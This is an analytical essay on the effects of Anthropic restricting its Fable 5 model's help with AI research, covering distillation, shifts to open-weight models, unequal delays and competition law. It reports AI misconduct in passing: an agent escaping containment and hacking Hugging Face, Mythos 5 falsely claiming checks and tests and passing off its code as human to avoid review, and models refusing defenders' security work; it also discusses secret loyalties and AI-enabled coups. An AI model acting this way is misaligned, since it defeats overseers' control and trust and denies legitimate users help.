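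Stopping distillation would be difficult and could cause other problems. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent completely while companies sell access to their best models. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Anthropic apologised in June for similar hidden limits, and users wrongly suspected of distillation would have the same reason to complain. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that some countermeasures could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats, such as hacking and leaks by insiders.

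Copying can also get around a block on research help. Many of the campaigns targeted programming and long agentic tasks, the skills that make a model useful for AI research. Alibaba's campaign also targeted kernel development, where Anthropic now limits Fable's help. A follower that successfully copies these skills has its own model for AI research, and Anthropic's classifiers don't apply to it.

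## Do restrictions push people towards open-weight models?

A user who loses access to one closed model can switch to another, but the new supplier could cut them off too. Nobody can take back an open-weight model. Its developer may stop releasing new versions, but anyone who has the parameters can keep running the old one, and hosting companies can keep renting it out. Critics of restrictions therefore expect each loss of access to make open-weight models more attractive. That would bring their developers users, money and researchers, and so speed up some of the labs that the restricting lab hoped to slow.

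Suppose a company earns $1,000 a month more with the best closed model than with an open-weight one, but would lose $20,000 in disrupted work each time it suddenly lost access. It should switch to the open-weight model if it expects to lose access more than once every 20 months. But if keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup cuts that loss to $2,000, the company should stay with the closed model unless it expects to lose access more than once every two months. So a company that is very worried about losing access may still send nearly all its work to the closed model.

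Angry statements after a restriction are weak evidence of its effects. Announcing that you are leaving is easy, but switching models takes some work, and building new ones takes far more. Usage also brings an open-weight developer less money than it would bring a closed lab, because other companies can host the model and often keep the revenue.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered that foreign nationals be barred from using it. Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from the next day. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with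 a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The order concerned cybersecurity, not AI research, but it showed customers that they could suddenly lose access to their best model. In late June, the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to get. If losing access drives people to open-weight models, people should have switched then.

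*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of the suspension, uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account. It concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took some of Anthropic's share. The table regroups the study's figures for each developer's share of tokens.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
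|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The five Chinese developers are known mainly for open-weight models, and their combined share did not rise during the suspension. Z.ai seems to have gained most of its users from the other four. The zeros for Z.ai are wrong, because its older model had nearly 2 per cent of traffic in early June according to the study's daily figures. Correcting them would make the combined share fall slightly more. Smaller open-weight developers could have gained a few points that are not in the table.

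The size of Anthropic's decline also depends on the baseline. The study measures it from the week of Fable's launch, when many people were trying the model. In the last full week of the suspension, OpenRouter's users sent Anthropic's models about 5.6 trillion tokens, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch. Customers had been able to use Fable for only three days, and they kept access to every other Claude model.

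Even Z.ai's gain has another explanation. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agentic work at about half the running cost. A good, cheap model can win users quickly even without a restriction. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1.

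### Usage over the whole year

An effect might take more than three weeks to appear because companies need time to test a new model and change their software. The next table therefore gives open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter and on a similar service run by the web company Vercel.

| Date | OpenRouter | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | 31% | |
| April 2026 | | 11% |
| 2 June 2026 | 69% | |
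| June 2026 | | 29% |
| July 2026 | | 36% |
| August 2026 | | 56% |
| Late November 2026 | 78% | |

On OpenRouter, about four-fifths of the year's rise came before the suspension. This comparison is approximate because the November and December figures are from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), while the June figure is from the investor Tunguz, who counted only traffic from named models. But Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) also reports a change before June. By mid-September, Chinese models had handled more tokens than American ones for 20 weeks in a row, so their lead began in late April.

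Vercel's figures fit a delayed effect better, because open-weight models' share rose most in July and August. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* puts that share at 28.4 per cent on 24 June, when Fable had been offline for twelve days, and 62 per cent on 22 August. Constellation Research warns against treating a single service like Vercel's as the whole market.

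However, the details of the rise suggest that price drove it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows DeepSeek's share of tokens rising from less than 1 per cent in April to 22.6 per cent in June, a gain larger than the whole 18-point rise in the open-weight share. In July DeepSeek overtook Google, taking most of the share that Google lost. Vercel found that this change was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. People who feared losing Claude would be unlikely to start by replacing Gemini in their personal assistants. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the average price per token on the service fell by 23.2 per cent in August, the month when open-weight models first took a majority.

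Price matters more than it used to because agents use so many tokens. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for one from a person. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19 per cent in December 2025 to 79 per cent in November. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so they cost roughly eight to ten times as much per token as open-weight ones. OpenRouter notes that only a few labs had models good enough for agent work at the start of the year, and that open-weight models became good enough later. A company that ran agents all day would have had strong reasons to switch to open-weight models even if no supplier had imposed restrictions.

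Token counts also overstate how many customers have moved. Fortune (2026) used data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, while OpenAI and Anthropic continued to dominate. On Vercel in June, when customers could use Fable for only three days, Anthropic still took 61 per cent of spending.

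Some customers who left Fable later in the year went to cheaper closed models. Anthropic's own Opus 5, launched in late July, soon overtook Fable in business spending, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, an article copied to the Link mailing list. OpenAI's revenue also jumped after it launched the cheaper GPT-5.6.

Governments reacted to the suspension faster than companies did, at least in public. The day after the order, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans were calling it a "wake-up call". Four days later, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at a technology fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). But even before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI, cloud computing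 and open-source software (Aldane, *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*).

The suspension may have made such plans more popular, but funding has been slower to arrive. In late November, Gupta (2026) pointed out in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU's planned €50 billion technology fund depends on private investors, whom Brussels can't force to invest. Even if the money arrives, a European model wouldn't necessarily be open-weight.

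### The bar on Chinese-controlled companies

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not sell Claude. It had never sold Claude in China, so the rule mainly affected subsidiaries abroad. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

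Zhipu, as Z.ai was then usually known, quickly offered departing Claude users 20 million free tokens and help with moving. The offer shows that an open-weight developer saw an opportunity, but figures for how many customers accepted do not seem to be public. ByteDance's coding tool Trae stopped offering Claude that November but kept models from OpenAI and Google, so its users could replace Claude without switching to an open-weight model.

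Some barred companies apparently kept using Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba evaded the restriction and was distilling Claude between May and July 2026, long after the bar, to improve its own models, some of them open-weight. But Alibaba would have been tempted to distill Claude even without the bar.

### Security researchers who moved

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse data from the attack, leading American models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Fortune reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against American companies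 limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

In this case, the restriction sent a user to an open-weight model. Other defenders tell similar stories. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI teaching company, writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's requests for security work. Chris Thompson, who founded a conference on offensive uses of AI, told Begeek (*À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, 2026) that inconsistent answers and changing limits were driving serious researchers to downloadable models such as GLM.

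None of these accounts shows how many researchers have moved, and some of the researchers had other reasons to move. Paolo Stagno, whose company CrowdFense deals in software vulnerabilities, told Begeek that his team uses frontier models to take software apart but prefers local models for finding flaws and writing attacks. He worries that a valuable flaw could leak through a cloud service or end up in training data, which would concern him even if the closed models never refused.

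Hugging Face's move was also only partial. Within days, OpenAI admitted the company to its programme for trusted security users and began helping it use OpenAI's models for defence. A developer that restricts its models may therefore lose fewer users if it offers a good way to apply for access. Anthropic has no such programme for AI researchers, but a blocked researcher still gets an answer from Opus 5, which is much better than a refusal during an attack.

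### Lessons from chips and satellites

Export controls on hardware have been in place longer, so substitutes have had more time to develop. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times its revenue in the same period of 2024.

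Huang wanted Washington to relax the controls, so he had reason to stress the damage. China was also funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Its main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The US began acting against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the second round, but the first round had nothing to do with a ban on AI chips. In 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips after Washington allowed some sales to resume. The controls probably sped up a plan that China already had.

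After three years of strong demand, Chinese chips were still not good substitutes for the restricted Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

Satellites are a clearer example of foreign suppliers designing products to avoid a restriction. In March 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, after a scandal over American companies that had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. A foreign satellite with even minor American parts then needed an American licence. The European company that became Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled parts, and China launched the first in 2007.

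American satellite manufacturers' share of world revenue fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 41 per cent by 2007, by the industry's own count. The controls were one cause, but European manufacturers were already improving and demand collapsed after the telecoms boom. Thales Alenia's substitute was less independent than the company had claimed. American investigators found that a supplier had sold controlled parts for it without licences, and Thales Alenia ended the line in 2013. Congress allowed the controls to be loosened that same year.

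Both controls resemble a limit on model use because they made American supply less reliable and gave foreign buyers a reason to fund alternatives. But the controls covered every American supplier and withheld a whole product, while Anthropic's limit on AI research covers only one company's newest models and a few kinds of task. Someone it blocks can still use Opus 5 or switch to OpenAI or Google, so they have much less reason to fund an alternative.

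Software is also much easier to replace than hardware. GLM-5.2 was handling nearly 300 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter within three days of its announcement, while the European satellite took years to design and build. A model restriction could move users much faster than hardware controls did, but those users can return just as fast. A chip factory remains after the sanctions end, whereas a programmer who tried GLM during the suspension could switch back to Fable by changing a line of code.

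### Would blocking AI research help have the same effect?

Anthropic estimated at launch that its restrictions would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, so only three requests in every 10,000 would move even if every blocked request went to an open-weight model. The loss could be larger, because a team that is blocked on one task may take all its work elsewhere. If 0.1 per cent of organisations left and each used a hundred times as much as the average customer, Anthropic would lose 10 per cent of its traffic, but there is no sign of a loss on that scale.

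Cancelling the restriction's effect wouldn't take much extra money, though. On Greenblatt's formula, an open-weight developer that loses 5 per cent of its research speed can make up for it by increasing both research labour and computing power by slightly over 5 per cent. If it spends $1 billion a year on research, that costs about $53 million a year.

Extra usage alone is unlikely to pay for this. Suppose GLM-5.2 earned $1 per million tokens, the average agents' owners paid on OpenRouter in January. At 300 billion tokens a day, it would bring in about $110 million a year. Yicai Global reports that Chinese developers' gross margins are mostly between 20 and 40 per cent, so the gross profit would be $22 million to $44 million, even if Z.ai hosted all of the usage and restrictions had caused all of it. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but GLM's price there is probably well below $1.

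Investors can provide far more. Z.ai raised about $4 billion in a Hong Kong share sale in July, after its share price had risen almost ninefold since January. If fear of American restrictions accounted for even a fiftieth of that sale, or $80 million, that would more than make up for a 5 per cent loss of research speed for a year. Nobody knows the actual share. Investors had many other reasons to buy, including a popular new model, and most of the rise in the share price could have happened without the suspension.

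Open-weight developers also had good reasons to build their models before these restrictions. A lab that is behind can win users and recruits by giving away what the leader sells. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released its first Kimi K2 that July, both before Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies. According to AsiaOne, Beijing promotes open models as part of its competition with the United States. Large models take months to develop, so those released in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence of what the June restriction caused labs to build.

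Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the six weeks before September. The lab may have been responding to customers' fears about access, or equally to cheap Chinese competition. Clearer evidence that restrictions push people towards open weights would be a developer that changed its plans after June and cited lost access, or a government that paid for an open-weight model it had previously declined to fund. Neither seems to have happened yet.

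Open-weight models can have restrictions too. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. AISI nevertheless found it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, and users can try to restore the missing skills with further training. Removing a model's ability to help with AI research in the same way would be harder, because ordinary programmers want much of the same knowledge.

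Governments could also restrict open-weight models. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Most companies would stop using the models if they were banned, even though the files would still exist. Developers can also keep their next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark after releasing its Llama models with open weights. Users could keep running the last open version, but it would soon fall behind. If the length of task that the best models can handle keeps doubling every four months, a year-old model will handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest one can.

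## Who is delayed most, and what does that do to power and scrutiny?

Anthropic applies the same limits to everyone who uses Fable, but users with fewer alternatives lose more. A rival lab with its own top model can use that model instead, while a university group or a nonprofit has to wait until somebody else sells or releases a good enough model. If the restriction mainly delays groups like these, it does little to slow dangerous development and leaves fewer people able to check what the leading labs are doing.

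### A model of unequal delay

Commey studies this problem for a different decision, which is whether to openly release a dual-use model, one that can help both attackers and defenders. If the lab withholds the model, each group finds substitutes at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Release makes a difference only in that case. If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, release therefore raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by

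*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Commey assumes, for illustration, that well-resourced adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. If the model is equally useful to both groups (*q* = 1), releasing it adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The adversaries gain less because they are more likely to have found a substitute by then. Under these assumptions, withholding the model therefore reduces the defenders' expected capability more than that of the adversaries it is meant to stop.

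The result is sensitive to how useful the model is to each group. Commey's baseline sets usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. The gain after one year is then 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, but for roughly the first seven months adversaries gain more, because few people in either group have found a substitute yet. In another example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release then adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders, which favours withholding. Commey chose all these rates to illustrate the argument, so the analysis can't determine which policy is right, only what one would need to measure before deciding.

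To apply the formula to Anthropic's restriction, replace the adversaries with rich rival labs, the defenders with academic and safety researchers, and open release with lifting the limits on AI research. This transfer relies on some doubtful assumptions:

- Commey treats a group as having either an adequate substitute or nothing. Someone Anthropic blocks still gets Opus 5, so *q* should cover only the difference between Opus 5 and Fable.
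- The groups find substitutes independently in the model. In reality, an open-weight release can supply everyone on the same day, although not everyone can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small group would have to rent access from a hosting company.
- Equal usefulness is unlikely. Anthropic's limits cover distributed training and chip design, which a large lab does every day and most academics never do.

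Lifting the limits would also be easier to reverse than an open release, because Anthropic would keep the parameters and could restore the limits the next day. Most of the downside that Commey assigns to irreversible releases therefore would not apply.

The paper's rates are too slow for this case as well. Leading closed labs tend to match each other within about two months, and open-weight developers take somewhat longer. The next table assumes that a rich rival finds a substitute after two months on average, and other outsiders after four. It applies the formula to three kinds of outsider, with invented figures for usefulness.

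| Outsider | Average wait | Usefulness of blocked help | Expected loss after 3 months | Expected loss after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich rival lab | 2 months | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Nonprofit that trains large open models | 4 months | 1 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| University group that studies existing models | 4 months | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Each loss is measured as a share of the gap between Fable and Opus 5. The nonprofit loses the most because it needs the blocked help as much as the rival does but has no top model of its own. The university group waits just as long but loses the least because it rarely asks for such help. The losses after three months matter more than those after six because Anthropic has released a new Fable model every two or three months, and each release starts another wait.

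The waits may currently differ by less than this, because a nonprofit can buy a competing model as soon as OpenAI or Google releases one. If those labs copied Anthropic's block, they would still have their own models, while everyone else would have to wait for an open-weight one. The restriction's effect on small developers therefore depends heavily on whether other labs adopt it.

### Who lost help in practice

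Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the organisations it blocks. Its launch estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic doesn't separate rival labs from doctoral students, so the evidence is mostly individual reports.

Some people lost access by mistake. Soon after Anthropic made the limits visible, one user reported that Fable had handed them over to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. The user thought the answer was good and said they would not have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told. A false positive like this does little harm when the fallback can do the job.

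The hidden limits probably did more harm to safety research. On the first day, a safety researcher asked friends in the field and found that almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and that they were reluctant to use Fable at all. Their confusion was reasonable, because a team that wants to make a model safer by changing its pretraining data needs a pretraining pipeline, and its questions about that pipeline look much like a competitor's. These researchers lost Fable's help even if the classifier would never have flagged them. Visible limits solve most of that problem, since a researcher can now try a request and see which model answers.

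Visible limits also help people who test models. Understanding AI reported that critics feared the policy would stop academics from benchmarking Fable or doing AI research in the public interest. With hidden limits, a low score could have meant that the model was weak or that Anthropic had weakened it for the test. Anthropic now gives programmers a separate refusal category, "frontier_llm", for blocked requests about AI development, so testers can count those refusals and report them alongside the score.

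In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment roughly supports this for small projects, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an outsider trains a large model.

Lambert builds open models, so he is closer to the nonprofit in the table. On launch day he wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the world's best model in his own professional field. He accepted that the limits would affect few users, but argued that those users matter because they help people outside a handful of companies understand the technology. His complaint about trust became much weaker when Anthropic made the limits visible, but his point about the value of this small group still holds. A nonprofit that publishes its data and training code lets others study how a large model comes to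 behave as it does, which no closed lab offers.

### What outsiders can check

Some failures show up only when people use a model for demanding research. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 lists several failures in which the model reported, without checking properly, that a production release was healthy, said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic could find these failures because its staff use the model for their own work.

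To learn how often such things happen during frontier training, an outsider would have to give the model similar work, which the classifiers are meant to block. Outsiders can still study the same tendencies in ordinary programming, but the restriction is aimed at the work where those tendencies matter most if AI systems are going to build their successors.

Anthropic lets chosen outsiders look more closely. METR and AISI tested Mythos 5, and the company gives some evaluators versions without the usual training against harmful answers. This access is valuable, and in some ways better than public access, but Anthropic decides who gets it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need enough capacity of their own to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Marciniak mostly blames the cost of computing power.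 A university with an unrestricted version of Fable still couldn't reproduce a frontier training run.

### Would trusted access solve the problem?

A trusted-access programme lets vetted people use abilities that a company withholds from the public. Anthropic's began informally. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, and in early June Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers. Anthropic has since set up application forms for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a small hospital can apply without connections, though it still needs Anthropic's approval.

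In a post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic promised professional biologists trusted access to the help they currently lack. It has made no similar promise to AI researchers. Its External Researcher Access Program offers free API credits, according to Anthropic's help page, but does not appear to lift any limits.

A safety team can show that it wants to make models more honest, but its training method may also make them more capable, and anyone can use the method once the team publishes it. A programme for AI researchers would therefore have to judge the project as well as the people.

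Commey suggests useful controls for a related case, where security teams need restricted help during an attack. The provider would authorise a particular job, have the team work in an isolated workspace, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and review the work afterwards. With similar controls, a safety group could study how models sabotage training without getting general help with a commercial training run. An independent body should judge the applications, because applying to the lab would mean revealing the group's plans to a competitor it might want to criticise.

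Commey also gives a reason not to leave the decision to the lab. A company keeps the profits from restricting a model but gets only part of the benefit when outsiders use it to protect people, so it may restrict too much. It can also restrict too little when it gives a model away to win users and others suffer the harm from misuse.

Early access helps only if researchers have time to use it. Suppose vetted researchers take an average of 1/μ years to turn access into working protection, and rivals find a substitute at rate λ. If nothing else ends the head start, the chance that the researchers finish first is

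μ / (μ + λ)

A safety project that takes six months on average (μ = 2) has a 25 per cent chance of finishing before rivals that catch up in two months on average (λ = 6). Its chance would have been about 60 per cent if the team had worked with Fable 5's underlying model for the estimated 114 days between training and release, and rivals had started catching up only at release. Access before launch may therefore help safety researchers much more than an exemption afterwards.

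### How a research advantage could concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. People who attempt coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace them and obey one leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into a system that go undetected in security tests and take effect after a government has deployed it. Or a few people could get exclusive access to superhuman AI abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

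Withholding research help is most relevant to exclusive access, because a research lead can compound. The same lead also matters more when progress is faster, so a lead that seems commercially ordinary now could be politically dangerous later. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, an extra month's lead lets the leader handle tasks about 19 per cent longer than it otherwise could. If the length doubles every month, the extra month lets the leader handle tasks twice as long.

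But Anthropic's limits alone do not create a lead of that kind. If outsiders lose 5 per cent of their research speed, the lead grows by only about half a month a year. The danger is greater if a lab uses the same reasoning to justify withholding a whole model, or freezes the fallback while its own systems improve.

Forethought's remedies are also narrower than equal access. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders, audit models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A lab could do much of this while still restricting commercial rivals, provided someone outside its leadership could use and inspect the same model.

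Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before any public release, where few rules apply. A misaligned system that helps with AI research could influence its successors until people lose control of them. Even if the systems behave as intended, a company could accumulate enormous power without governments or the public noticing. An industrial company normally has to hire thousands of people to grow quickly, but one staffed largely by AI may grow with little outward sign.

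Stix and colleagues propose that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, create bodies to oversee that use, and share information about it with governments. These measures address the problem more directly than lifting the limits on Fable would, because an outsider with unrestricted access to Fable would still know almost nothing about Anthropic's Model 2 or what the staff ask it to do.

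### The case for fewer capable developers

People can favour having fewer developers without completely trusting the leader. Even when every developer means well, having more of them raises the chance that one will misjudge a risk and go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A handful of powerful companies may also be easier to manage than dozens.

Coordination gets harder quickly as the number of labs grows. Three labs that want to check on one another form three pairs, while ten form 45. Labs also race less in Gan's model when there are fewer of them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic has said that any slowdown would need to be coordinated worldwide. If so, each new developer at the frontier is another party that can refuse to sign an agreement or can later leave it. Governments could also inspect a few large sites more easily than many smaller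 ones.

Wider access can also help people with no other route to a dangerous capability. In Commey's formula, λ is close to zero for a group that would almost never find a substitute, so release gives that group nearly the whole benefit. Commey compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 38.2 per cent of cases in the quarter with the most opportunistic misuse, and in 2.5 per cent in the quarter with the least. Whether controlled access is best in this comparison therefore depends strongly on the level of opportunistic misuse, but the percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions.

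This is a better argument for restricting help with hacking or biology than for restricting help with AI research. Anyone with a laptop can use advice about a software flaw immediately, but someone who learns how to run distributed training still needs thousands of chips, and a company with that many chips is unlikely to be a casual misuser. However, as better methods reduce the number of chips needed, research help could let more groups build dangerous systems in a few years.

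Having more developers also gives thieves more places to steal a dangerous model's parameters. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also assessed the risk that, with the general release, its model might undermine research inside other large AI developers. If five labs all used one model to write their training code, and that model had a flaw nobody had found, the same hidden error could enter five new systems at once. Limiting Fable's help with frontier training reduces that risk, as long as the labs don't all turn to another shared model.

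One reply to the worry about concentrated power is that spreading capability doesn't necessarily give it to people who will check the leader. Some of the labs that gain may answer to authoritarian governments, and others may have weaker security or no interest in safety. A world with one careful leader and several weaker rivals could be safer than one with eight equally powerful developers, any of which could use that power recklessly.

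The benefits of having only two or three labs can justify Anthropic's restriction only if it keeps some developers away from the frontier. Slowing their research by 2 to 5 per cent probably won't do that, and even a 25 per cent slowdown may only delay a rich developer. Stronger security for model parameters and controls on large stocks of chips would do more to limit the number of dangerous developers. Supporters might still value a modest delay as one measure among several, but they should not credit it with those benefits.

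### One Western project or several?

Forethought has also studied a more extreme form of concentration. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The merged project would probably involve the American government.

Merging the Western labs into a single project would end the race between them, which could leave more time for safety. The effect on the race with China is unclear. The project could pull further ahead by pooling chips and researchers, but without domestic competition it might also become slow and bureaucratic. China might also see the project as a threat and speed up.

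A single project could also be either more or less secure than several companies. Fewer organisations would hold the secrets, and the government could help protect one project better than it protects several companies. But the project would be a more attractive target, so foreign states would put more effort into breaking in.

Hadshar and Davidson find the effects on power clearer. Several projects can watch one another, and competition pushes them to sell their best systems, which keeps the rest of society closer to the frontier. A single project faces less of that pressure, and the few people who control it have fewer rivals able to stop them. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure but lean against merging projects for this reason. They think it matters more to make whichever arrangement emerges a good one.

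A lab that withholds research help moves slightly towards a single leading project but gets few of the benefits that Hadshar and Davidson identify. It doesn't pool chips, bring in public oversight or end the race, because its rivals carry on separately with somewhat worse tools. It does raise part of the same concern about power. Anthropic does better on access than a single project would, because it still faces competitors and sells a model very close to its best public one.

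### May a leading supplier stop customers from building rivals?

Competition law provides a partial answer to this question, but this depends on how powerful the supplier is. Read literally, the ban on competing products in Anthropic's consumer terms could cover a student who trains a small image classifier. But it is much less restrictive than a general ban on competing with Anthropic, because customers may build a rival with other tools. A competing lab may therefore still use Claude to draft its letters.

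In the United States, even a monopolist can usually choose whom to help. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court treated the duty to help a rival as a rare exception. It had upheld such a duty in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where the larger of two ski operators ended a profitable joint ticket and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. A blocked lab might argue that Anthropic has likewise stopped selling research help it used to sell. Anthropic could answer that it still sells the older model, that it has a safety reason, and that it never promised customers its newest model.

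Facebook is a closer precedent. It let outside apps connect to its platform but for years barred those that copied its main functions. The Federal Trade Commission and most states sued in 2020, partly over that rule. A federal judge dismissed this part of the case in 2021, ruling that a general policy of refusing to help competitors was not unlawful. In 2023, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the states' case.

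European law is somewhat less forgiving of a dominant company. Under *Bronner* (1998), a refusal to supply a rival is generally unlawful only if the rival can't do without the product, the refusal would probably eliminate competition, and the supplier has no good justification. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the first condition in a case about Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that when a company built its platform for others to use as well, such a refusal can be unlawful even if the rival could do without the platform. Anthropic also built Claude's API for others to use, so a blocked developer might rely on this case. The court accepted threats to the platform's own security as a possible justification. The danger that a rival will build unsafe AI is a different kind of reason, and Anthropic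 could not assume that the court would accept it.

A challenger would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant, and the evidence for that is weak. Rivals' models are close to its own, and although it had 61 per cent of spending on Vercel's service in June, that service covers only part of the market. The legal risk would grow if the restriction worked as its critics fear, because a lab that pulled far ahead while its rivals struggled without its model would look much more like a monopolist withholding something they need.

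Antitrust law is stricter when companies act together. Each lab can lawfully adopt a clause like Anthropic's on its own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse research help to everyone else, they would risk an antitrust case for a group boycott, and a safety motive might not protect them legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Labs that want a common rule would face less legal risk if a government imposed it.

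Marciniak thinks competition law is not enough on its own, because a company can act like a private regulator without breaking that law. Marciniak worries most when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Claude is important to many AI researchers, but they can replace it, and since June they have been able to see when Anthropic blocks them. They have no independent body to appeal to.
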